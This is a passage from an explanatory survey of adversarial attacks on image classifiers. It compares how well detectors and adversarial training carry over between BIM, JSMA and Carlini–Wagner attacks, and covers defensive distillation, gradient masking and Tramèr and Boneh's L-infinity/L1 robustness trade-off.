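| SVHN | 0.890 | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.902 |

BIM-B was the hardest attack to detect on MNIST and the easiest on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, density must have outweighed the misleading uncertainty. JSMA's score there is closer to BIM-B's than to BIM-A's, but similar scores don't imply similar images, because one attack may stand out on density and another on uncertainty.

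These scores don't measure cross-attack transfer. Feinman and colleagues trained the regression on examples from all the attacks pooled together, so it had already seen every attack in the table. They describe the method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm", which is true of the two features but not of the weights. The study therefore shows that BIM-A and JSMA affect the features in similar ways, without showing that a detector trained on one would catch the other. (In the attacks described earlier, Carlini and Wagner evaded both features.)

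Other tests of the same features disagree about JSMA on colour images. Ma and colleagues measured a ROC-AUC of 0.889 on CIFAR-10, close to the original result. But Yang and colleagues, using a different network and training on Carlini–Wagner images, measured only 0.614. At 5% false positives, their detector caught 10% of JSMA images and 37% of BIM images, whereas the other three detectors they tested caught a larger share of JSMA images than of BIM images. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) also found that the features worked well against JSMA on MNIST and SVHN but poorly on CIFAR-10.

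### Training on one stopping point and testing on another

Ma and colleagues come closer to measuring how the stopping rule affects transfer, because they trained on FGSM alone. Their uncertainty detector scored 0.817 on BIM-A and 0.868 on JSMA, but 0.027 on BIM-B. The detector is a logistic regression with one feature, so it can only rank images by uncertainty or by the reverse. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.027 into 0.973, which is also what the detector scored after training on BIM-B. Uncertainty therefore separated BIM-B images from the others very well, but the detector trained on FGSM ranked them in the wrong direction.

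Adding density doesn't always prevent this. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) trained a detector with both features on FGSM images from CIFAR-10. The detector scored 0.856 on Carlini–Wagner images and 0.851 on DeepFool, two attacks that search for the smallest successful change. On PGD, which normally runs for a fixed number of steps, it scored 0.027, compared with 0.979 after training on PGD. The Mahalanobis detector also fell below chance on PGD, at 0.298, although Lee and colleagues had found that it transferred almost perfectly from FGSM to BIM. So whether the reversal occurs depends on the network and the set-up as well as the features.

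One detector did transfer from BIM-A to BIM-B. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, designed a classifier that compares an image's activations with prototypes, each linked to a picture of a typical member of one class. Their detector checks whether the image and the best-matching prototype's picture show the same class. If an attack makes the network label a dog as a cat, the picture shows a cat while the image still shows a dog, however confident the network is.

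On CIFAR-10, the detector trained on BIM-A had a ROC-AUC of 0.975 on BIM-A and 0.950 on BIM-B. Training on BIM-B instead raised the BIM-B score to 1.00, so training on BIM-A gave about 90% of the improvement over chance (0.5) that training on BIM-B gave. On SVHN it gave about 83%. Nakka and Salzmann report results only for the training attack that transferred best on each dataset, which biases these figures upward, and they didn't test JSMA.

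They also retested Feinman and colleagues' features, training the detector on the same attack used to test it. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, ROC-AUC was 0.797 for BIM-A and 0.992 for BIM-B, much as in the original study. On their prototype-based network, the order reversed, with 0.857 for BIM-A and 0.625 for BIM-B. Running BIM for longer can therefore make it easier or harder to detect with the same features, depending on the network attacked.

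### Confidence as a separate setting

The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the others before the attack counts as successful. Researchers can use it to change where the attack stops without changing the rest of the attack.

Lu and colleagues used this setting to test the LID detector on CIFAR-10, training it each time on images with the same confidence as the test images. It caught 89% of attacked images at a setting of 0 but only 43% at 20, and its ROC-AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.832. Training the detector on five confidence levels at once didn't help. It then caught only 45% of attacked images at 0 and still 43% at 20.

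Yang and colleagues found the opposite order. They trained detectors on confidence settings from 1 to 29 and tested them at 0 (low confidence) and 50 (high confidence). At a 5% false positive rate, ML-LOO caught 21% of the low-confidence images and 94% of the high-confidence ones. Feinman and colleagues' features caught 9% and 59%, and LID caught 6% and 43%. LID's result at high confidence is about the same as in Lu and colleagues' test, so the two studies disagree about low-confidence images. LID detects these very well if it trains only on them, but badly if it trains on more confident ones. *SafetyNet* (2017) also found confident adversarial images easier to detect, because they tended to produce more abnormal activation patterns.

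Kalita and Singh (2026) confirm in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that confidence can mislead. When they used low confidence to detect PGD images at an L-infinity limit of 2/255, the ROC-AUC was 0.37, so the classifier was more confident on a random attacked image than on a random clean one 63% of the time. Checking whether the label and the confidence stayed stable under six mild changes, such as a small rotation, blur or JPEG compression, gave a ROC-AUC of 0.83.

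They also prove that a change can flip the label only if

lead ≤ √2 · ‖change in the logits‖

In the four-pixel example, moving the logits by only 0.035 flips the label of the BIM-A image, while the BIM-B image requires a move of 1.63. Running the attack for longer should therefore help the attacker evade this check too. The check still worked on PGD images, presumably because mild changes moved their logits unusually far. An attacker who included stability in the attack's objective could evade the check, but fooled the classifier much less often.

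Stronger attacks can also raise uncertainty. In a small demonstration, *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) found that dropout uncertainty rose under both FGSM and PGD, and more under PGD. A sensible precaution is to test high and low uncertainty separately as signs of an attack, as *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) did for PGD.

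### The test that would decide the matter

To find out whether the stopping point matters more than the pixel pattern, researchers could train one detector on each of BIM-A, BIM-B and JSMA and test all three on all three attacks. They would use the same network and clean images throughout, and set every threshold to give the same false-positive rate, say 5%. The two explanations predict different results:

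| Pair of attacks | If the stopping point matters most | If the pixel pattern matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIM-A and JSMA | Good transfer | Poor transfer |
| BIM-A and BIM-B | Poor transfer | Good transfer |
| BIM-B and JSMA | Poor transfer | Poor transfer |

Good transfer between all three would instead suggest that the attacks leave a common trace. ROC-AUC would also be worth reporting, since a score well below 0.5 reveals a reversed feature, which a low catch rate alone does not. Including a version of JSMA that continues past the first success would strengthen the test. If the stopping point matters most, a detector trained on BIM-B should catch that version but miss ordinary JSMA.

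For the uncertainty feature on its own, Ma and colleagues' results allow a good guess at the outcome. Their detectors trained on BIM-A and JSMA must have treated high uncertainty as suspicious, as the FGSM-trained one did, while the one trained on BIM-B must have done the opposite. The implied ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 is roughly:

| Trained on | Tested on BIM-A | Tested on BIM-B | Tested on JSMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
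| BIM-A | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| BIM-B | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| JSMA | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

We would expect this pattern if the stopping point matters most. But most of the entries are inferences rather than measurements, and they cover one feature on one network. A detector with many features could behave differently.

No published study appears to cover all nine combinations. Ma and colleagues left a full cross-attack comparison to future work. Monteiro and colleagues trained on both BIM and JSMA but didn't cover BIM-B. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) tested every pairing of eight attacks, including BIM but not JSMA, and didn't separate BIM-A from BIM-B. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained on a fast-gradient attack and PGD together and tested on four others, but also left out JSMA.

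*Toward Robust Image Classification* (Alshemali, Graham and Kalita, 2019) tests a detector against both attacks but doesn't state where BIM stopped. On MNIST, the detector labelled 98.3% of images correctly in the JSMA test and 96.4% in the BIM test. It passes any image with low dropout uncertainty as clean and applies a second check, which reclassifies five crops of the image, only to borderline cases. Most images from an attack that behaved like BIM-B on CIFAR-10 would not reach that second check.

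## Whether training a classifier against one attack protects it from the other

A defender can also retrain the classifier to resist attacks. Defensive distillation, one of the first defences of this kind, appeared to stop both JSMA and FGSM, the one-step attack that BIM repeats, but its success came from a weakness in the attacks.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, add a setting T, called the temperature, to the softmax:

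F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when T is 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 when T is 10. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature on the usual labels.
2. Run it on the training images and record its softmax outputs at that temperature.
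3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those outputs as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

The new labels carry more information than a single correct class. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to discourage overconfidence and make the network less sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

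They tested the defence with JSMA, aiming each of 100 images at all nine wrong classes and allowing at most 112 changed values:

| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. Papernot and colleagues warned that other attacks might still work. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tested the defence against FGSM on MNIST. With ε at 0.3, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 88.03% to below 1.5%. From these results, the defence appeared to give excellent protection against both a sparse attack and a dense one.

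Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explain why JSMA failed against distilled networks. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns much larger logits to compensate, and the sum of their absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. At a temperature of 1, logits this large make the softmax derivatives almost vanish, which stalls the softmax version of JSMA, and presumably FGSM too. The logit version already has the fault of weighting every class other than the target equally, and larger logits make that fault worse.

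Dividing the logits by T before applying the softmax restores the derivatives without changing which class scores highest. Carlini and Wagner also simplified JSMA's scoring rule and picked one pixel at a time. Against a distilled network, their modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. They concede that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but nothing in it suggests that distillation helped.

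Stronger attacks didn't need this repair. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner introduced separate attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity, which succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. JSMA had always been a weak test. On an ordinary MNIST network, it changed an average of 45 or 56 pixels, depending on the version, while the new L0 attack changed 16. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks can also defeat distillation.

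Label smoothing, a related defence, trains a network with a target of 0.9 instead of 1 for the correct class, and small positive targets for the others. According to Papernot and colleagues, Warde-Farley and Goodfellow found that it partly resisted FGSM, but JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. Papernot and colleagues suggest that smoothing may stop simple one-step attacks but not stronger iterative ones. If so, the number of steps could explain the difference as well as the number of pixels changed.

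### The DEEPSEC comparison

DEEPSEC, a platform published in 2019, compares many defences under many attacks, so its results bear on how far protection carries over from one attack to another. However, Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, calls them "fundamentally flawed and misleading". One of his objections is that DEEPSEC made its adversarial examples on undefended models and then used the same images to test the defended ones.

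Even a useless defence can appear to work when it is tested on adversarial examples made for another model. More than half of the BIM images that fooled one of Kurakin and colleagues' two undefended Inception v3 networks failed to fool the other, so the second network would have appeared to stop them if someone had presented it as a defended model. Such a test measures how well adversarial examples transfer between models, whereas an attacker with white-box access would make new ones for the defended model.

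### Adversarial training within an L-infinity limit

Adversarial training makes new attacks on the current classifier throughout training. It looks for weights w that minimise

the average over training images of max J(x + δ, y; w), where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

The exact maximum is too hard to compute for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. For each batch of images, the defender runs PGD on the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. According to *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, this training was the de facto standard by 2019, usually with an L-infinity limit, which is easy to enforce by clipping.

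Unlike distillation, adversarial training has held up against attackers who know about it, but only for the kind of change used in training. On MNIST, the change to each pixel is typically limited to 0.3, and JSMA exceeds that limit when it turns a black pixel white, a change of 1. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), which describes adversarial training in the same way, lists JSMA separately as an attack designed to keep the L0 size low, meaning that it changes few pixels.

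### Why L-infinity training can leave sparse attacks open

In the four-pixel example from earlier, the weights on the lead had absolute values of (6, 1, 1, 1). Spreading the same total of 9 evenly, as (2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25), did not change the effect of BIM, but it reduced the largest effect of a 0.25 change to one pixel from 1.5 to 0.56. A defender who measures only robustness to BIM therefore can't tell the two classifiers apart.

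L-infinity training can even favour the uneven classifier. Suppose that pixel i differs from a neutral value by mᵢ, in the direction that supports the correct class. The correct class's lead after BIM is then

Σ |wᵢ| · mᵢ − ε · Σ |wᵢ| = Σ |wᵢ| · (mᵢ − ε)

For a fixed total weight, this is highest when all the weight is on the pixel with the largest mᵢ. Weight on any pixel with mᵢ below ε lowers the result, because BIM can more than cancel that pixel's evidence. A one-pixel attack of size θ subtracts θ times the largest weight instead, which favours an even spread. With m at (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the leads are:

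| Weights | Clean lead | After BIM, ε = 0.3 | After one pixel changes by 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (9, 0, 0, 0) | 4.50 | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| (6, 1, 1, 1) | 3.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| (2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25) | 2.48 | −0.23 | 1.35 |

The ranking under BIM is the exact reverse of the ranking under the one-pixel attack. Real training would rarely produce a classifier that relies on a single pixel, because individual pixels are noisy and combining several reduces the noise.

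The linear case shows that resistance to BIM doesn't guarantee resistance to a sparse attack, but it doesn't show that L-infinity training must make a deep network more vulnerable to JSMA. Training may also lower the total weight. If it cut the total from 9 to 3 while keeping the clean lead the same, changing one pixel by 0.25 could reduce the lead by at most 0.75, even with all the weight on that pixel. That is half the reduction for the (6, 1, 1, 1) classifier, so some protection would carry over.

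The linear formulas also describe JSMA's large steps in a deep network only roughly, so finding out how much protection against one attack carries over to the other requires measurements on trained networks.

### A proved trade-off

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, credit Demontis and colleagues with showing the trade-off for linear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh's own proof covers every classifier, but only for one artificial kind of data.

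In their data, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability at least one half. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α. If α = 3 and d = 10,000, then η = 0.03. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sign of their sum gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time.

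An L-infinity attacker with a limit of 2η, or 0.06 in this example, can shift every weak feature until the whole group looks like the other class. An L1 attacker, who has a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, can reverse the strong feature with a limit of 2. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem states that for any classifier f

½ · (error under the L-infinity attack + error under the L1 attack) ≥ ½

Always giving the same label achieves an average error of one half, so no classifier can do better than that.

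The proof considers inputs whose strong feature comes from class +1 and whose weak features come from class −1. The L-infinity attacker can produce them from class +1 by shifting the weak features. The L1 attacker can produce inputs with exactly the same distribution from class −1 by reversing the strong feature. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so any answer that is right under one attack is wrong under the other. The same holds with the classes swapped. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 1, and the best attacks within the limits can only lower them.

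Tramèr and Boneh state the theorem for L1, but the L1 attacker in the proof changes only one feature, so the same argument works for an L0 attacker who may change one feature by 2. L-infinity and L0 robustness are therefore also incompatible in this setting.

The result depends on the data and the sizes of the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh describe other settings for the same kind of data in which a non-linear classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks. They also stress that such data are much simpler than real images. They conjecture that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial patterns that resemble the weak features.

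### What carried over on real images

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on one kind of attack at a time and tested them on the others. On MNIST, the limits were 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. The worst-case column counts an image as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails.

| MNIST network trained on | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Worst case |
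| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |

No protection carried over between L-infinity and L1 in either direction. L1 and L2 training did protect against each other to a large extent.

On CIFAR-10, where the limits were 4/255 for L-infinity and 2,000/255 for L1, the results were less extreme:

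| CIFAR-10 network trained on | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |

Training against L-infinity attacks gave about a quarter of the accuracy under L1 attacks that training directly against L1 did. Training against L1 attacks gave about three-quarters of the accuracy under L-infinity attacks that training directly against L-infinity did. So the complete incompatibility in the theorem doesn't hold for these photographs at these attack sizes, and a defender who could train against only one kind of attack would do better to choose L1.

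These L1 results are only indirect evidence about JSMA. As Zhong and Liu point out, changes within an L1 limit need not be sparse. An L1 limit of 10 lets an attacker turn ten black pixels white, but it also allows a change of about 0.013 to all 784 pixels. JSMA limits the number of pixels changed, and its successful attacks on MNIST changed about 32 on average, often from black to white. Many JSMA images therefore lie far outside an L1 limit of 10, and a network that resists L1 attacks of that size could still fail against JSMA.

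### How a sparse attack can miss a weakness

How much protection seems to carry over also depends on the attack used to test it. Tramèr and Boneh tested an MNIST network trained on L-infinity attacks against two L1 attacks. A gradient-based attack left accuracy at 66.9%, while the Pointwise Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs, cut it to 15.0%. With the gradient-based attack alone, most of the protection would have seemed to carry over to L1.

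They traced the difference to the network's first layer, which had learned filters of the form

max(0, α · (x − 0.3))

The output is zero for any pixel x up to 0.3, so these filters block the change when an L-infinity attack raises a black pixel to 0.3. An L1 attack can turn the same pixel white, which gives an output of 0.42 when α is 0.6. But the filter's gradient is also zero below 0.3, so an attack that follows gradients gets no indication that a larger change would work, an effect called gradient masking.

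Tramèr and Boneh didn't test JSMA, but it might suffer from the same problem, since it ranks pixels by their derivatives. With θ at 1, any black pixel it picks would still pass the threshold, but the derivatives would be a poor guide to which pixels to pick. A low success rate for JSMA on such a network would therefore be weak evidence of real protection.

The filters work much like the 1-bit squeezer, which also removes BIM's changes to digits but not JSMA's white pixels. Training this network against L-infinity attacks made it ignore faint changes, which does not help against large ones.

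### Training against several kinds of change

One remedy is to train on more than one kind of attack. Tramèr and Boneh made an adversarial version of each training image for each attack type, then compared two strategies: "max", which trains only on the version with the highest loss, and "avg", which trains on all of them equally. If the L-infinity, L1 and L2 versions of an image had losses of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.7, "max" would use only the L1 version, while "avg" would minimise the mean of all three losses, which is 0.8.

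| Dataset and strategy | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| MNIST, max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | – | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10, max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |

Both strategies had higher worst-case accuracy than every network trained on a single attack, but neither matched those networks on the attack each was trained against. If one network matched all of them, and classified the same images correctly under every attack, its worst-case accuracy would be 71.8% on MNIST and 66.2% on CIFAR-10. The best results were 52.4% and 61.1%. On MNIST, gradient masking explains part of the gap. The networks again learned threshold filters, which stopped the gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks used in training but not attacks that need no gradients.

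On CIFAR-10, these networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images even under attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised images because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks.

Training on several attacks also takes more computation. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used 40 steps for the L-infinity attack and 100 each for L1 and L2. Making all three versions of an image therefore takes 240 steps, six times as many as making the L-infinity version alone.

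*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposes MSD, which builds one adversarial example instead of several. At each iteration, it computes an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 step from the current image and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The attack can therefore switch between types of step while building the example, whereas the "max" strategy compares only finished examples.

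An attacker can also mix two kinds of change in one image, for example by using half of each limit. Against a linear classifier, this is never more effective than the stronger attack alone. If BIM alone would lower the lead by 1.35 and a one-pixel change would lower it by 1.5, half of each lowers it by 1.425. On CIFAR-10, mixing L-infinity and L1 changes cut the "max" network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, a small drop that Tramèr and Boneh consider consistent with the linear prediction. Mixing L-infinity changes with small rotations and shifts had a larger effect on MNIST, lowering accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% for a network trained on both.

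### Training on sparse attacks directly

To protect against JSMA, a defender can train on adversarial examples made under an L0 limit. Zhong and Liu's tests of PGD₀ training showed that training on a weak attack gives little protection against stronger ones. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes sAT and sTRADES, which both train on Sparse-PGD examples, as the most effective methods.

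Sparse-PGD needs many gradients per image, so the 2025 paper also tries training on a one-step attack. This leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak training attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. It happens because a single step chooses poor pixel locations. Softer labels and a loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness make training more stable. The paper reports the best results so far for fast training of this kind.

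JSMA images could be poor training examples for a similar reason. JSMA takes many steps but still picks pixels that are far from the best. A network trained on its images might learn to resist changes to the pixels JSMA tends to pick and remain vulnerable at others. Sparse-PGD can drop poorly chosen pixels, so it is a better training attack even for a defender mainly concerned with JSMA.
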